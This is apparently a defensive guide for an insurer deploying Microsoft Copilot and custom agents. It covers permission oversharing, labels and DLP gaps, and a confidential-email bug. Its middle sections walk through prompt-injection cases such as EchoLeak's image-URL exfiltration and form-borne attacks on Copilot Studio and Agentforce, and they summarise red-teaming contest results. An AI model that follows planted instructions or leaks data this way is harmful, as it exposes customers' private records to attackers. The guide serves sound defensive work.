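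The software then places the remaining passages in the model's input. The model does not check permissions itself, so its answer can include passages that an earlier mistake let through. Each passage is also separated from the rest of its document, so a paragraph from page nine comes without the word "draft" if that word appears only on page one. A passage may also contain instructions that an outsider planted.

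Finally, an assistant's answer may reach people whose permissions it didn't check. Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of others who can read the reply. Microsoft warns the person asking about this, and administrators can turn the agent off.

An answer can pass every permission check and still be wrong to send. Suppose two people injured in the same collision both claim from the insurer, and one handler looks after both claims. B is allowed to search both files for that handler, but a draft letter to one claimant should not mention the other's back surgery. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* makes this distinction between having legitimate access to information and using it appropriately. File permissions do not record what a particular letter is for, so the handler has to catch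 the mistake.

To find out later which step failed, the insurer needs a log of the search as well as the answer. *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026) proposes recording the query, who made it, which sources and versions came back, and why the system allowed or refused each one. This is one independent researcher's design, not a tested standard, but it would let the insurer tell a wrong permission from a failed check. Copilot's audit log records that a search took place, but administrators need a separate tool to see the prompt and the response.

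### Files that nobody would have found

John (2026) reports for *Fortune*, in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, that many employees have permission to see far more than anyone intended. According to the article, a TikTok sketch from December 2026 exaggerates this real problem. In the sketch, a fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests she plan for her job ending in February.

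Oversharing has ordinary causes. A team opens a site to the whole company for one project and never restricts access again. Someone creates a link that works for all staff because it is quicker than entering each person's name. An employee changes department but stays in the old department's access group.

Before AI search, these mistakes often did little harm because the file was hard to find. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that the makers of permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious people, but that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Employees can also come across such files without looking for them. Brenda asked about her goals and didn't know the file existed.

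Copilot works within the existing permissions, so the fault lies in those permissions, and the lasting repair is to correct them. The company would have had the same fault without the AI, but Copilot makes the exposed information easier to find. Employees could already search SharePoint by keyword, though they had to think to look for a file, then open and read it. Copilot can match a question to a file that shares none of its words and put the one damaging sentence in the answer.

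Sources differ on how much a company-wide link exposes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) warns that such links automatically make information available to Copilot. According to Microsoft, such a link does not add the file to the company-wide index, and the file enters an employee's personal index only after that employee clicks the link. If Microsoft is right, a site open to everyone is a bigger risk than a forgotten link. An administrator can test Microsoft's claim in an hour with a dummy file and two ordinary accounts.

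### The sum for 50,000 files

Suppose B's platform holds 50,000 files and the insurer lets all 2,000 staff ask questions about them. If 2% of the files, or 1,000, are open to everyone by mistake, any employee can now get their contents by asking a question, even though B has not changed any permissions.

In an access review, people check who can open what and remove access nobody needs. This reduces the number of permission errors, by an amount that depends on where the reviewers look and how many errors they catch. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

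| Situation | Files still open by mistake |
|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 |
| Review of every file, closing 90% of the errors | 100 |
| Review of only the busiest sites, which hold 600 of the errors, closing 90% of those | 460 |
| Review of every file, then a year in which staff add 5,000 files with the same 2% error rate | 200 |

Starting with the busiest sites is sensible if time is short, but a forgotten redundancy plan is probably on one that few people use. The last row shows that one review is not enough, because the review corrected old files but did not change how staff share new ones.

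Reviewing every file also takes a long time. At one minute each, 50,000 files take about 830 hours, or five months for one full-time employee. Reviewing whole sites or folders is much faster but misses individual files that have their own sharing links.

The insurer can estimate its error rate before committing to any of this. If it checks 200 files at random and finds 4 wrongly open, its best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, or 250 to 2,500 files. With 20 errors in a sample of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 600 to 1,500 files. The error rate doesn't measure how sensitive the files are, and exposing one list of planned dismissals can do more damage than exposing hundreds of old rotas, so a second, smaller sample from personnel, legal and medical folders would be worthwhile.

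### What the 2026 figures measure

Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reported in July that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits if buyers worry about Microsoft 365's settings. The survey measures security leaders' fears and responses, not how many files were exposed, though a company could have good reason to delay Copilot without that count.

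Bargury says Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. This is closer to evidence of actual harm, but Bargury gives no number, and Zenity sells monitoring for agents.

Microsoft's own figure is that 32% of surveyed organisations' data security incidents involve generative AI tools. This covers more than oversharing, since it also includes incidents such as an employee pasting a customer list into a public chatbot. Microsoft's deployment guide calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations meet when they introduce Copilot. This carries some weight because it is an awkward admission for a company that sells Copilot, although Microsoft also sells the tools for securing it.

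These figures make it likely that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether the insurer's own rate is 0.2% or 20%. The insurer can estimate that rate by checking a sample of its files.

### What a label does and does not block

A "Highly Confidential" label may not stop Copilot from reading a file. Before promising the legal department that Copilot cannot read a file, administrators should check which usage rights the label grants and whether any rule makes Copilot act on the label, according to *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026).

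Some labels encrypt a document, and the encryption comes with usage rights. One right lets a person view the document and another lets them copy text out of it. Microsoft says Copilot will not summarise the document for an employee who has only the right to view it, though it may offer a link to it. The person who applied the encryption always has both rights, so Copilot can still use the document for that person.

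The rule belongs to data loss prevention (DLP), software that blocks sensitive data from going where company policy forbids. A DLP rule can keep the content of items with chosen labels out of Copilot's answers, whether or not the label encrypts them. Microsoft lists several gaps:

- The rule does not cover emails sent before 1 January 2025, or calendar invitations.
- DLP does not scan a file that an employee uploads with a question.
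- A blocked file can still appear among the answer's citations. A title such as "Redundancies March, final" gives away most of the secret.
- A change to the rule can take up to four hours to have effect.

The rule at first covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft announced that, starting in mid-April 2026, the rule would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them.

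Old files are harder, because many have no label. A label on a SharePoint site does not pass to the files in it, so a site marked "Confidential" can be full of files that the rule does not cover. A new Microsoft tool can add a default label to old files that nobody has edited since the company set up labelling. Redmond's *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (2026) calls it a good idea but notes that each company gets only one such policy, covering at most ten sites. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to keep Cowork from using files that software has classed as sensitive, even if they have no label. This change is estimated for January 2027.

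New files can also lack the protection their sources had. If Copilot writes a report from a confidential file, the report needs the same label. According to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), files that Copilot generates have taken the highest label among their sources since July 2026. This works only if the sources have labels, and Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.

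### The confidential-email fault

Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their companies had set DLP rules of this kind to prevent it. John reports that Microsoft acknowledged a code error.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how Copilot should have responded. Its author sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. The rule was working, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

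Microsoft's notices to customers, as the trade press reported them, give this sequence:

- 21 January: the date Microsoft gives for the start of the issue, and the day customers first reported it.
- 3 February: Microsoft issued a service alert and began deploying a fix within three hours.
- 10 February: the fix was still rolling out.
- 20 February: Microsoft said it had dealt with the cause and that the fix had reached most of the affected systems.

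The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days before the alert, and some companies may still have been waiting for the fix after 30 days. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, it is unclear whether the fault began on 21 January or customers first noticed it then. The notices that TechInformed examined do not give the number of companies or emails affected.

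A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That fits the known facts, because the users had written the emails themselves. The spokesperson also said that Microsoft's "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is harder to accept. The companies' settings may have been intact, but Copilot did not apply the rule whose whole purpose was to keep labelled email out of it.

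The direct harm was probably small for most users, who already knew what they had written. But a manager who asks Copilot to summarize the week for the team, and sends the result without reading it closely, could reveal a confidential negotiation. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside companies.

A company can repeat the Project Bunny test itself. The insurer could keep a made-up labelled email in each of the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts, and ask the assistant about each one every week. In January, these checks would have revealed the fault well before Microsoft's alert.

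### When the agent can also change records

If an agent can write as well as read, a permission error lets it damage records. Suppose employees can also edit 250 of the insurer's 1,000 wrongly open files. An employee who asks the agent to "update the excess in all the flood documents" could change files belonging to a department they have never dealt with. An access review that covers only who can open a file will miss these editing permissions.

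A wrong entry also becomes a source for later answers. If B writes "excess waived" into a claim by mistake, a search next month retrieves that entry and B bases its next draft on it. A handler who checks the draft against the record won't catch the mistake, because the record contains it too.

Changes are often easier to reverse than leaks. An administrator can often restore an old version of a file, but nobody can make Brenda forget her leaving date. In November 2026 Microsoft warned customers to prepare for an agent "going rogue and accidentally deleting content", and announced a rewind function and wider backups. But returning a claim to yesterday's version also removes the correct changes that handlers made today, and it does not recall a letter that has already gone out. Before B gets permission to write, the insurer needs a log of the old value, the new value and the request behind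 each change. B should be able to edit only the fields its task requires, which for a reply to a customer may be a single draft field.

### Choosing and ordering the controls

| Control | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access review | Time from people who know the files, repeated regularly | Sites that reviewers skip, and files that staff overshare afterwards |
| Labels with a rule or encryption | Labelling old files; some legitimate questions go unanswered | Unlabelled files, titles, uploads and software faults |
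| Excluding sites from search | Staff who need those files lose the AI search, and sometimes ordinary search too | Sensitive files on other sites; the permissions stay wrong |
| Staged release | A later start for most staff | Errors that the first users never run into |

Excluding sites is the fastest of these measures. Restricted Content Discovery, a setting available to every company with Copilot licences, hides chosen sites from Copilot. An older setting removes a site from the company-wide index, but Microsoft says it also removes the site from ordinary search. It does not apply to personal indexes, so Copilot may still find a file for an employee who has already worked on it.

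Access reviews are becoming easier. Microsoft's SharePoint Admin Agent, on general release since November 2026, can give administrators a prioritized list of overshared sites. Someone who knows the work still has to decide whether 400 people need access to the flood archive.

Office 365 for IT Pros argues for restricting access first, to give a company time for the slower controls. That order suits the insurer because hiding the personnel, legal and board sites takes an afternoon, while labelling and reviewing them could take months. But a hidden site no longer causes trouble, so the review may never happen. The insurer should give each exclusion an owner and an end date.

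For a staged release, Microsoft suggests a pilot of two to four days with a few users who have access to low-risk content, along with a check of the 100 most visited sites. This takes little effort and can show whether the product works, but it is a poor test for oversharing because the pilot avoids the dangerous files. The insurer could add a day on which two testers, using the account of an ordinary new employee, ask about salaries, redundancies, medical reports and disputed claims. If that account can see something through a company-wide permission, so can the other 1,998 staff, and the insurer should fix it before the next group gets access.

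## How text from outsiders can steer an agent

File permissions control which files an agent can open, but they do not make the contents safe to read. Anyone who writes to the insurer can include a sentence that Deployment B's model takes as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The attacker needs only a way to get text into the model's input, not a password or an account at the insurer.

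Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In jailbreaking, a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, as when a claims handler asks for a summary and a stranger's text changes what the system does. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they regard an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. The insurer, however, is responsible for protecting its own claims files.

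### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Most business software keeps commands and data apart. When a claims system looks up a customer, it can send the database a fixed command and pass the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the vendor's instructions, the claims handler's request and the customer's letter as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

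Developers can mark where each part of the input came from. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model never to carry out commands found inside them. Training a model to respect these labels makes it less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the software can't enforce them because they are part of the same input as everything else. A model's behavior also varies from run to run, so a system may ignore a planted instruction once and follow it the next time.

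Ordinary letters also contain many requests that B should notice. If a claimant asks the insurer to write to a new address, B should tell the handler. If another asks for a copy of a neighbour's medical report, B should not fetch it. Both requests are polite and in plain English. They differ in whether the claimant has the authority to make them, which the wording may not reveal. A list of forbidden words therefore can't separate the two letters in the way that a web form can reject a postcode containing forbidden characters.

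### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison calls the combination of these three conditions the "lethal trifecta":

- The system has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted text, meaning text that an attacker could have written or altered.
- It has an outbound channel.

When a system meets all three conditions, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it collect private data and send them the result. If any condition is missing, this kind of theft fails. The insurer's three deployments meet the conditions to different degrees.

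| Deployment | Private data | Untrusted text | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, writing and meetings | Pasted text and meetings only | Customers' letters that staff paste in | None intended, though a link or image in an answer could be one |
| B, claims replies | The claims files | Letters stored in those files | The reply, once a handler sends it, and possibly links or images in the draft |
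| C, repair bookings | Vehicle and contact details, plus anything else its account can open | Garages' answers | Messages to garages, which nobody approves |

An attacker can steal little through A, because an instruction planted in a pasted letter could expose only the text in the same conversation, and much of that text may be the attacker's own letter. An attacker could steal more if a handler pastes several customers' letters into one conversation.

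B is riskier than its lack of outside tools suggests, because its replies go to the people who write the letters. If a letter led B to search another customer's claim and include a detail from it, the draft would already be addressed to the attacker. Only the handler's review could stop the leak. A handler who knows the claim would spot a stranger's name but might miss an extra policy number in a long letter.

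C meets all three conditions, with nobody in between. How much data it could lose depends on the account it uses. If C receives only the two or three fields it needs for one booking, a hostile garage can get little beyond what C would have sent anyway. If the engineers gave C an account with access to the whole claims database, the garage could ask for all of it. The descriptions that outside tools supply to an agent can also carry hostile text.

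The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to change an outcome doesn't need an outbound channel, so a deployment that is safe from data theft can still produce decisions that an outsider has influenced. For example, a claimant's letter could make A's summary leave out a policy exclusion, or make B's draft offer a payment. A garage's answer could lead C to accept a date three weeks later than necessary.

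### EchoLeak and the image that carried data out

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that they could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, has the public identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral trace the route:

- **What came in:** an email from outside the company that looked like ordinary business text.
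- **What Copilot could reach:** the employee's emails and the files that the employee could open. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, retrieval could place the hostile email in the input beside internal documents.
- **Where data left:** Copilot's answer included an image from the web, and the image's address contained the stolen details. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, so the details left without a click.
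- **What changed afterwards:** Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw on 11 June and said it had no evidence of attackers using it.

The researchers got past all three of Copilot's safeguards along this route. One filter looked for injected instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from.

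At the time, Copilot could not send email by itself, but data could still get out through the screen that displayed its answers. A buyer reviewing its features would have seen that it read company data and answered questions, with no obvious way to send anything to a stranger. The insurer therefore can't tell from a list of B's tools alone whether B can leak data. Somebody also has to check whether the window that shows B's drafts loads images or previews links from the web.

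Willison's records list dozens of demonstrations similar to EchoLeak, including ones against ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. These earlier cases make it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. EchoLeak was a severe case in a series that had been running for two years and has continued since. In August 2026 Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw, found by the security firm Varonis, that let attackers take data through a crafted web link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*.

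### Two agents that read forms

Attackers could exploit two flaws reported in April 2026 using only a form that outsiders could fill in. One was in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and the other was in Agentforce, the agent product of the sales-software company Salesforce. The security firm Capsule Security found both, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* describes the architecture of each.

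| | Copilot Studio | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| What came in | Text in a SharePoint form | Text in a public form for sales enquiries |
| What the agent could reach | Customer data, through connected actions | Records of sales leads |
| Where data left | Email to an address the attacker controlled | Email |
| What changed afterwards | Microsoft patched the flaw | Salesforce patched the flaw |

The Copilot Studio flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5. Microsoft published *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 22 January, before the April news coverage. Exploiting the flaw required no login and no action by an employee.

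The OECD's machine-written page describes both flaws as exploited in practice, but the known cases are demonstrations by researchers. In the public record for the Microsoft flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation two days after publication, which is too early to rule out later attacks.

In EchoLeak, the outbound channel was a side effect of how the software displayed answers, whereas these agents sent data out by email, which was one of their normal functions. A stranger could query them through a form. There are good reasons for an agent that handles enquiries to read the form, look up the customer and send a reply, and a company could approve each step separately without noticing that together they meet all three conditions.

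The company could also do more to prevent this than it could with EchoLeak. Only Microsoft could change how Copilot displayed images, but a company that sets up an enquiry agent can often decide which records the agent can open and whether it can send email. The company could let the agent send only a standard acknowledgement to the person who filled in the form, and have an employee send any reply containing customer data.

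The severity scores do not account for any one company's data. A 7.5 flaw in an agent that can open every customer record could harm the insurer more than a 9.3 flaw in an assistant used by three people. A patch closes only the route that researchers reported. After both patches, the models still received form text and instructions in the same input.

### What tests have measured

#### The January 2025 hijacking test

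The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published an early government test in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a test kit from the university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on an ordinary task came across planted text with instructions to do something else. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the planted task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time.

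CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the tested model. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The same attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although the testers hadn't designed them for those settings. The model had become good at resisting attacks that its developers could already have seen.

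#### The public contests

Later testers therefore invited outsiders to devise attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs with imitation tools. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records, and every model failed at least once.

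Contestants could type to the agent as its user or plant text in material it would read. The direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and the planted ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The size of the gap is approximate because the two methods did not cover exactly the same jobs. The higher rate for planted text is a concern for deployments like B and C, whose attackers would mostly have to use that method.

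*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a follow-up contest that tested only planted text. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier figure of 27.1% is a share of sessions rather than attempts, so the drop does not show how much models improved.

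Attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but seldom the other way round, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. An attacker who finds text that works on the most resistant model can therefore try it on companies that use less resistant ones.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agent products already in use. Testing a product is more useful to a buyer than testing the model alone, because it includes the product's filters and tools.

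#### Figures from September 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed prompt injection results. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers five tests, and the results depend heavily on the attacker and the type of work. The "filters" column shows the effect of safeguards designed to detect injection.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without filters | With filters |
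|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from past contests, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not given |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
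| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The first row looks reassuring for B, because none of the successful attacks in that test came from the scenarios about ordinary tool use. The third row is a reason for caution, though Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know their target's setup, and repeated attempts may get them caught.

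That reply is stronger for C than for B, because the insurer designed C itself and an outsider would have to guess at its instructions and tools. B comes from a vendor, so an attacker may be able to buy the same product, practise on it in private and send the insurer only the text that works.

A result of zero can also reflect a weak attacker. In February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding setting failed, VentureBeat reported. By September, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against a later model, Opus 5, when the filters were off. Opus 5 also did worse on the contest-based test after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when The Decoder reported on the model's release and 4.8% in September, after the additions.

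Models have nonetheless become better at resisting these attacks. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), though the two tests may not have used identical attackers.

Hostile text sent to one model may be read by another. Anthropic runs a separate filter for requests that might help with hacking, and this filter passes some requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter meant to limit hacking help had made these attacks easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

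### From one attempt to two hundred

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can be likely to work at least once over many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87%. At 0.1%, it is still about 18%.

Sending text costs an attacker almost nothing. The insurer would probably notice 200 strange letters about one claim, but would probably miss them if each were about a different claim. An attacker can also target many companies. Anthropic points out that one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent vulnerable to it.

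Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually gives too high a number. The table compares the formula's predictions with test results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five planted tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
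| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is that an average doesn't show how much success rates differ between situations. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but 200 attempts in one situation succeed at least once in only about 49% of cases, because the attack can't work in half of the situations. CAISI's five planted tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, and some were much harder to get an agent to carry out than others.

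The formula can also give a number that is too low, because it assumes that the 200th attempt is no better than the first, while a human attacker learns from failures. The insurer can't calculate its own risk from a vendor's percentage because it doesn't know how many hostile letters will arrive or how good they will be. It can instead assume that one will eventually work, and ask what that letter could make B do.

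### Defences and what they cost

#### Trained resistance

The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions from untrusted text, and the benefit is large. On the attacks from past contests, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 6.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran this test but Anthropic published it, and the other companies' models may or may not have had additional safeguards switched on.

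A more capable model is not always harder to steer. Zou and colleagues found little consistent relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to prompt injection. In Anthropic's coding test with the stronger attacker and no filters, attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 91% against the more capable Opus 5. A company that chooses a model because it writes well should check its prompt injection results separately.

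The drawback is that a model may also ignore instructions it should follow, for example when a handler asks it to work through the checklist in an attached file. Anthropic's injection results don't measure this, because they count only successful attacks. The insurer can test for it with 20 of its own documents that contain legitimate instructions.

#### Filters

A filter is separate software that inspects text before the model acts on it, or inspects an action before the system carries it out. Anthropic uses both kinds. In the coding test, filters on incoming text cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 57% to 13% against Fable 5.1 and from 91% to 18% against Opus 5. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. In the browser test, where Anthropic also checked outgoing actions, none of the 1,100 attempts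 against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he calls a failing grade in web security. His objection is fair when an attacker can keep trying, and EchoLeak got past a filter built to catch such attacks. But a filter is worth having as a second layer because it can stop clumsy attacks and alert somebody to a persistent attacker.

Filters take time and hold up legitimate messages. In an invented example, B receives 10,000 letters a month, of which 20 are hostile. The filter catches 95% of the hostile letters but also stops 1% of the legitimate ones, so one hostile letter gets through and about 100 ordinary customers wait for someone to release theirs. The insurer should ask the vendor for the real figures for both rates, because a filter can catch more attacks simply by stopping more letters of every kind.

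#### Removing one of the three conditions

This defence works even if an attack goes undetected. If B's window loads nothing from the web, the EchoLeak route is closed however well an attacker writes. Establishing this does not require measuring how often attacks by that route succeed, but the defence does not cover routes the designers overlooked.

The cost depends on which condition goes:

- **Untrusted text.** Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. This may suit a team that uses Copilot mainly for internal documents, but it would make B useless, since answering customers' letters is its whole job.
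- **Private data.** The insurer could limit B to the one claim it is answering. A hostile letter could then expose only that claim, which the claimant may largely know already. Handlers would lose the ability to ask how the insurer treated similar flood damage last year.
- **The outbound channel.** Blocking web images and link previews costs handlers almost nothing. Blocking replies would defeat the purpose, so a person has to remain between B's draft and the customer.

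For B, the best combination is probably to search one claim at a time and load nothing from the web. Handlers who need to compare old claims could use a separate search tool that never drafts letters.

#### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of tools

An agent that must read hostile text can still choose its actions without relying on that text. In one such design, the system fixes the steps from the user's request before it opens any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the outside text and can return only certain kinds of answer. CaMeL is a published design along these lines, and Willison has called it a promising new direction.

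C's task suits this approach. Ordinary code would send the repair details, wait for the answer and enter a date in the claim. A model with no tools would read the garage's message and return a date, "no date available" or "ask a person". The code would check that any date returned is a working day within the next month. The garage's message could not make C open another claim or send another message, because the code fixes the sequence of actions. It could still contain a false date that passes the check.

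C would lose some flexibility. A garage may reply that it needs photographs first, or that its other branch has an earlier slot, and C could no longer handle this by itself. If 15 of every 100 replies were like that, an employee would handle those 15. The insurer can estimate the real number by reading a few hundred past replies before it redesigns anything.

### Who can apply each defence

| Defence | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
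|---|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | The vendor chooses the model | The vendor, although some platforms let customers choose | The insurer chooses the model |
| Filters | The vendor | The vendor; the insurer can add its own only if the platform allows it | The insurer, with its own or bought software |
| Removing a condition | The vendor controls the display; the insurer keeps company files disconnected | The insurer limits data and actions in the settings; the vendor controls the display | The insurer's engineers |
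| Keeping untrusted text away from tool choice | Not needed, since A has no tools | The vendor | The insurer's engineers |

The insurer has the most options and the most work with C. Nobody else will notice if its engineers connect a new data source that supplies the missing third condition. Willison similarly points out that when people combine tools from different suppliers, each vendor can repair only its own product, not the combination.

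For B, the insurer depends on the vendor for much of its protection. It should ask whether drafts can load anything from the web, whether the vendor can confine retrieval to one claim, and how often attacks succeeded when the vendor tested the complete product, not just the underlying model, against an attacker who adapts over repeated attempts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a vendor that promises complete protection has probably not tested its product hard enough.

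## Whose authority an agent acts with

If a planted instruction gets past an agent's defences, the damage depends on the agent's delegated authority, which is the set of permissions it uses when acting for a person or the company. Two agents with the same model and tools can have completely different permissions, and the staff who use them usually can't see the difference.

### Four arrangements

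An agent can act with the rights of whoever is using it, run on the credentials of the employee who made it, use a shared service account (an account for software instead of a person), or have its own identity.

| Arrangement | What a user can obtain | Whom the log names | When the maker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user's rights | What that user could open anyway | The user, and ideally the agent too | Access stays the same, but the agent needs a new maintainer |
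| Maker's credentials | Whatever the maker can open | The maker | The agent may stop, or keep a leaver's rights |
| Shared service account | Whatever the account can open | The account | The agent keeps running, and the leaver may still know the password |
| Own identity | Whatever the agent can open, unless the system also checks the user | The agent | The agent keeps running and needs a new owner |

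An agent can act with a user's rights through a token, a piece of data that it presents to other systems as proof of its access. Microsoft's tokens of this kind list the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, so a log can show that the agent opened a file for a particular clerk. Employees can also use a cruder method and give the agent their own password, or run it on their computer under their own account. The log then lists the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent made a payment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this kind of password sharing as common.

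When an agent runs with its maker's credentials, the log is misleading as well as incomplete. If a manager builds an agent and 50 colleagues use it, the log shows the manager opening the files, even when the manager is on holiday. If the manager resigns, closing their account may stop the agent. ProArch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agents*, a consultancy's guide, advises companies to export the agent and reassign it to another account rather than delete the old account immediately. This prevents an outage, but if the old account stays active in the meantime, the agent still has the access rights of someone who has left the company.

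A shared service account keeps working when an employee leaves, which is one reason engineers like it. But if two agents and a nightly report all use the same account, the insurer can't tell from the log which of them changed a claim. It also can't revoke access for one without changing the password for all three.

Giving an agent its own identity lets a company identify the agent's actions in the logs and disable it separately, but doesn't limit what users can obtain through it. If the agent's account has broad rights, everyone who can talk to the agent can use those rights, just as with a shared account.

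### The access rule

Let *U* be the set of things the user may do, *A* the set of things the agent may do, and *T* the set of things the current task needs. Each member of a set is one action on one record, such as "read claim 4071" or "change the address on claim 4071". Safe delegation allows only the actions that are in all three sets:

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

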